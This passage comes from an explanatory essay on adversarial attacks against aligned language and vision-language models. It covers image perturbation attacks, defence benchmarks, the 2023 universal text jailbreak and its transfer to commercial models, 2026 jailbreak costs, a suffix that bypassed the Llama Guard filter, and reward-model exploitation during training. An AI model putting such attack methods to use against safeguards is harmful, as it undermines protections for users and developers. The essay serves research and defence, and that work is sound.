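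These findings support the argument in Carlini and colleagues' ethics appendix that their attack would not apply directly to closed products. A company that lightly retrains a public model has less protection, since an attacker can obtain the original, which is very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they tried hard to make attacks transfer and mostly failed, but do not claim that transfer is impossible. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report considerably better transfer, so companies cannot depend on attacks failing to transfer as they did in 2024.

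### How far defences have come

The most detailed recent evidence on defence comes from Malik, Naseer and Khan's *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026). They studied how much a more robust vision encoder would help, working mainly with a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They used the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, which trains a model on the most damaging altered images an attack can find.

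They compared the standard CLIP encoder with FARE, an earlier defence that retrains CLIP against attacks but keeps its output close to the original so it fits into existing models. For their own defence, they built LLaVA around an encoder that other researchers had trained against attacks from the start, on pictures and captions from across the web. In a final version, they also trained the language model and the projection on attacked pictures. The attacker had white-box access, could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, and tried to spoil the model's captions and its answers to questions about pictures.

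| Version of LLaVA | Captions, normal | Captions, attacked | Questions, normal | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder and further robust training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people, and higher is better. Most of the improvement comes from changing the encoder, which suggests that much of the weakness in these systems lies there. Robust training of the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP, it lowered the caption score on unaltered images to 54.8, and the score under attack was close to zero. A robust encoder trained only on ImageNet also did badly. The need for a very large and varied training set fits the earlier proof by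 Schmidt and co-workers that robust learning can take many more examples than ordinary learning.

In *ADPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) proposed another defence, which trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean pictures and reject the outputs that attacks produce. Malik and colleagues found that it did better than FARE but was similarly limited under their strongest attack.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether altered images could make a model abusive, as well as spoil its captions. They repeated the test of Qi and colleagues with about 1,200 prompts that invite toxic text, allowing image changes of up to 16, 64 and 128 brightness steps. The standard model gave 573, 503 and 541 toxic replies (42% to 48% of the prompts), and their best robust model gave 196, 252 and 261 (16% to 22%). FARE reduced toxic replies at the two smaller limits but gave 626 at the largest, more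 than the standard model.

Malik and colleagues report no figures for unaltered pictures in this test, so the attack may not have caused all of the remaining toxic replies. Mini GPT-4 had given toxic replies to 29% of such prompts with an unaltered picture, by the same automatic measure. The defence could therefore be more effective than it appears.

Any picture allowed under the 16-step limit is also allowed under the 64-step limit, so raising the limit can't make the worst case milder. Yet the standard model's count fell from 573 to 503. The attack therefore missed pictures at least as bad as ones it had already found, and a better search might raise the robust model's count too.

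Defences that need less computation change the picture just before the model reads it. Qi and colleagues had neutralised their own attack by adding noise and then cleaning the picture with an image-generating model, but didn't know whether this would work against an attacker who planned for it. Malik and colleagues found that random noise alone brought standard LLaVA up to about the level of the robust models on captions and questions, even when the attacker knew noise would be added. They add that this does not protect against an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence, the kind a worst-case test assumes.

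## The conjecture about text and the response of alignment researchers

Carlini and colleagues ended their paper by conjecturing that a better optimisation attack may be able to make an otherwise aligned language model produce harmful output from text alone. They conceded that they could not prove this but thought their evidence was strong, because language models produce harmful output when an attacker feeds them suitable vectors through an image, and because the text attacks of the time missed solutions that were known to exist.

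### What the two reasons support

The second reason only removes an objection, because it makes the failed attacks on Vicuna poor evidence of safety without providing evidence of danger.

The positive case therefore rests on the images, and it has a gap. Let e(X) be the sequence of vectors that a model looks up for a text X of n tokens, and let Gen now take vectors as its input. The image experiment showed that harmful vectors exist:

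$$\texttt{isToxic}(\texttt{Gen}(z))=\text{true}\quad\text{for some } z\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times d},$$

where d is the length of each vector. The conjecture needs a text X for which isToxic(Gen(e(X))) is true. A vocabulary of V tokens allows only Vⁿ different values of e(X), which are isolated points in a continuous space, and the harmful z need not be one of them.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same gap from the attacker's side in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). If an attacker optimises the vectors freely, he said, the chance that the result corresponds to real words is zero. An attacker therefore can't translate a harmful image into text, but some other text could still work. A tiny change to the vectors usually leaves the model's output the same, so harmful inputs fill whole regions of the space. Such a region may also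 contain texts. Carlini and colleagues did not measure how large these regions are.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, made images that cause a model to behave as if it had read a chosen text, such as the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome. Images can therefore reproduce some effects of text, but the conjecture requires the converse.

Hand-written jailbreaks were arguably better evidence for the conjecture than either of the paper's reasons. These texts had already made at least some aligned models produce harmful output, but it was still unclear whether an automatic search could find such texts reliably.

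### The attack of July 2023

About a month after the preprint, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) answered the conjecture with an automatic text attack that made Vicuna try to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Its six authors included Carlini, Nasr and Kolter, but not Schmidt.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether their attack could make the model produce an exact harmful text, a task closer to the earlier experiment. They compared their attack with older ones, including GBDA, which Carlini and colleagues had used, and AutoPrompt, from 2020. The table gives success rates over 100 cases.

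| Attack | Vicuna, exact text | Vicuna, harmful request | LLaMA-2-Chat, exact text | LLaMA-2-Chat, harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| New attack | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

The exact texts were 16 tokens long on average. Carlini and colleagues had tried to elicit only one to three tokens, and ARCA, the better of their two attacks, had succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a much higher success rate on much longer targets leaves little doubt that the earlier search was weak. A success can also be interpreted without a special test set, because anyone can read the harmful output.

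When Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt the same goal as their own attack, it succeeded on 95% of harmful requests to Vicuna, almost as many as theirs. A better search therefore explains little of the improvement on that task over earlier results from 2023. The goal had probably become easier, since any attempt to comply counted and the model did not have to say a particular word. The better search mattered much more for exact texts and for LLaMA-2-Chat. The conjecture was right, though it emphasised only better optimisation.

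Zou and colleagues then tested attack texts made on open models against commercial ones. Their introduction gives success rates of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, which makes GPT-4 look more vulnerable than it was. In their detailed results, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1 and 2.1% for Claude 2. These figures count a request as a success if any of several attack texts worked. Without an attack, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

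The high success rate on GPT-3.5 may be due to developing the attacks on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore a partial copy of the target. Zou and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits the later finding that altered images transfer mainly between near-copies of a model. They also suspected that a filter in front of Claude 2 accounted for some of its resistance.

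"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" cites the earlier paper mainly as evidence that existing automatic attacks could not reliably break aligned models, and as one source of the observation that a model that starts to comply tends to continue. The caption of its first figure answers the question in the earlier paper's title: "Aligned LLMs are not adversarially aligned." In his 2023 slides, Carlini presented the two papers as one argument, moving from the image attacks to the failed text attacks and then to the new text attack, and ended with nearly the same sentence.

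### Text attacks in 2026

Some companies changed their models to resist these particular attacks soon after publication. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Leo Schwinn and co-authors point out that outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had merely hidden the weakness.

By mid-2026 the best-protected products had become far harder to break, but others had not. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or computer security. For xAI's Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked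 in every field tested cost $58. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

This doesn't reverse the answer from 2023. FAR AI's tools recombined known jailbreaking techniques, and the companies keep their models' weights secret, so the test fell short of a worst case. FAR AI says the result is not a certificate of safety. It also tested whole products, in which filters and monitors back up the model's training to refuse.

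Those outer layers may account for much of the product's resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for computer attacks, yet FAR AI could not break the product that included the model. OpenAI's tests differ from FAR AI's, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, refused 91.5% in OpenAI's tests, which suggests that training the model itself to refuse has improved as well.

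Specialists still find jailbreaks that work on recent models. In spring 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. The security company 0DIN reports that 11 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count for Fable 5 is probably too low, because 0DIN lost access before it finished testing.

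FAR AI and 0DIN can both be right about Fable 5, because a jailbreak can work on one request without working on three-quarters of them. Under the definition that Carlini and colleagues used, a model is not adversarially aligned if even one input makes it produce harmful output. Even the best models of mid-2026 did not meet that standard, though finding such an input took much more effort than in 2023. In a statement that 0DIN quotes, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance.

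### Does one failure matter?

Alignment researchers seem to have published few direct responses to the paper. Zou and colleagues built on it, but two of them had co-written it. Most of the debate relevant to its argument is about the general question or related papers, and some of that debate predates the paper.

In a few sentences of the introduction, Carlini and colleagues note that some alignment researchers, among them Stuart Russell, believe that sufficiently advanced models must be aligned to prevent an existential risk to humanity. If so, they write, an attack that makes such a model misaligned "even once would be devastating". They don't endorse the premise, but add that today's models face practical security risks in any case, and that alignment training which ignores optimised inputs is unlikely to remove either kind of risk.

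The experiments fall far short of showing that such attacks would be "devastating". They made a model write bad text in one conversation and left its weights unchanged. A single attack of this kind would be catastrophic only if the model had the ability to do enormous damage and the access to do it before anyone stepped in. A chatbot whose answers a person reads meets neither condition, though an agent that controls money or critical equipment might meet both.

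Sceptics of this line of work tend to question its threat model, the assumptions about who attacks and what they gain. They can do so while accepting every experimental result. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining a petty crime usually gains nothing that a web search wouldn't provide, and Kolter conceded this about the chatbots of 2023. He argued that the danger is more serious when companies build language models into larger systems that read material from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection and similar attacks.

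One of Kolter's examples was Llama Guard, a model that Meta had just released to classify messages as safe or unsafe. On the day of the release, Kolter's group found a piece of text that made the model classify a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. Kolter said that the same text worked on anything. Meta had not claimed that Llama Guard could resist such attacks, but a filter gives little protection against attackers who can bypass it.

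Bailey and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, took the threat from images equally seriously. They warned in a September 2023 preprint that if these attacks prove as hard to stop as those on small image classifiers, a solution might be many years away, "if it even exists".

### Attacks on the systems that do the aligning

FAR AI had proposed different priorities three months before the paper appeared. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published on 5 March 2023, it argued that an aligned main system is not necessarily dangerous even if attackers can exploit it. It worried more about helper systems, the models that developers use to train or check the main one.

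Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why. The training relies on a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences and scores the main system's answers. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, that answer is an adversarial example for it, and training will push the main system towards it even if nobody intends an attack. FAR AI notes that reward models for text give high scores to gibberish, and that developers have to restrain the training to keep the main system from producing it. Exploiting the reward model in this way can spoil the chatbot's behaviour for everyone, whereas an attack on a finished chatbot spoils one conversation.

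FAR AI rated the risk for several approaches to alignment and called its ratings subjective. It rated the risk high for training on a learned reward and for scalable oversight, in which models help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It rated the risk low to medium for systems that imitate human examples, because imitation gives the main system little incentive to fool anyone. Tools that inspect a finished model got the same rating, provided their results aren't used to train it.

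FAR AI had evidence against relying on models to lose the weakness as they became more capable. Its researchers had trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo's own training. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any person. FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the economy and society, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

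FAR AI qualified its claim about main systems for the last of these cases. If a very capable system were truly aligned with people's interests but attackers could always trick it, its alignment would not be enough, and a hostile state would have a strong incentive to try. This is close to the worry in the 2023 paper. The two positions differ mainly over which weakness deserves attention first. FAR AI has the better argument for systems still in training, since the pressure on a helper exists whether or not anyone attacks. The paper's concern is more direct for a system already in use.

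### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

In July 2024, Carlini spoke to alignment researchers at the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024). In the talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he described his own field as a cautionary tale. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, with very little progress. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off after 2020. To show how easily people fool themselves, Carlini took a defence that a leading security conference had published that year and changed one character in the code that tested it. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell to 5%, compared with 92% on ordinary pictures.

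He therefore advised his audience not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one they could solve only by also solving adversarial examples. Adversarial alignment, as the 2023 paper defines it, is such a problem, as is carrying out any plan that fails if a model misbehaves on even one input. The advice is still consistent with the paper, which used worst-case inputs to measure models without claiming that this would make them safe. It also resembles FAR AI's preference for alignment methods that tolerate some exploitable parts.

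Carlini gave a reason for worst-case testing that applies even if no one attacks the model in practice. If someone trying hard to make a model deceive its user can't succeed, the model won't do it by accident either. This reasoning holds only if the attacker searches well and can reach every situation that might arise by chance.

Adam Gleave of FAR AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because an attacker has far fewer possible changes to make. But he expected defences for text to be much harder to evaluate. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Image researchers have a reliable way to search for failures, but nobody has a formula for determining exactly when an answer amounts to instructions for a bomb.

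Russell drew a different lesson at the same workshop. According to the organisers' recap, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), he argued that adding safety measures to existing systems is ineffective and that developers should design AI with formal guarantees from the start, as engineers do in aviation. A guarantee would settle whether a stronger attack could succeed where earlier ones failed, but the methods for producing one do not yet scale to large language models.

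### What to measure instead

Schwinn and co-authors, writing in 2025, took up the problem of evaluation. They define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended training objective when someone alters its input. Let δ* be the largest change in the model's output that any permitted alteration can cause. Attacks and mathematical guarantees bound it from opposite sides:

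$$\underline{\delta}\;\le\;\delta^{*}\;\le\;\overline{\delta}$$

The lower bound is the worst change that an attack has found, and the upper bound comes from a proof. Researchers lack useful proofs for large language models, so they depend on attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues make three complaints about these evaluations. First, the definitions are vague, because a test of adversarial alignment mixes the question of what the model should do with the question of whether it keeps doing it under attack. Some benchmarks, for instance, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, though some developers never trained their models to avoid this. Second, the evaluations are complex and hard to reproduce. They often use another language model to assess harm, and a company may change that model without notice. Third, researchers put too much effort into breaking the newest commercial products,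 which outsiders can't inspect.

Schwinn and colleagues cite the 2023 paper once, for the view that attacks on language models are weak mainly because of their optimisation algorithms. Two of their remedies also resemble its methods. They recommend narrow targets such as slurs, which a program can detect without a judge, much as the word search of Carlini and colleagues did. They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a specific hidden input. Testers who attack this model know a solution in advance, as in the brute-force tests on GPT-2. To support their complaint about unreliable measurement, they also cite a 2021 review of evaluation failures in machine learning that Schmidt co-wrote.

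"Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?" acknowledges a serious objection to its own proposal. People have broken most leading models by rewording a request, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Research built on slurs and hidden keys could produce excellent search algorithms and still miss such failures. Narrow tests are therefore a good way to find out whether an attack works, but a poor substitute for letting skilled people try to break the finished product.
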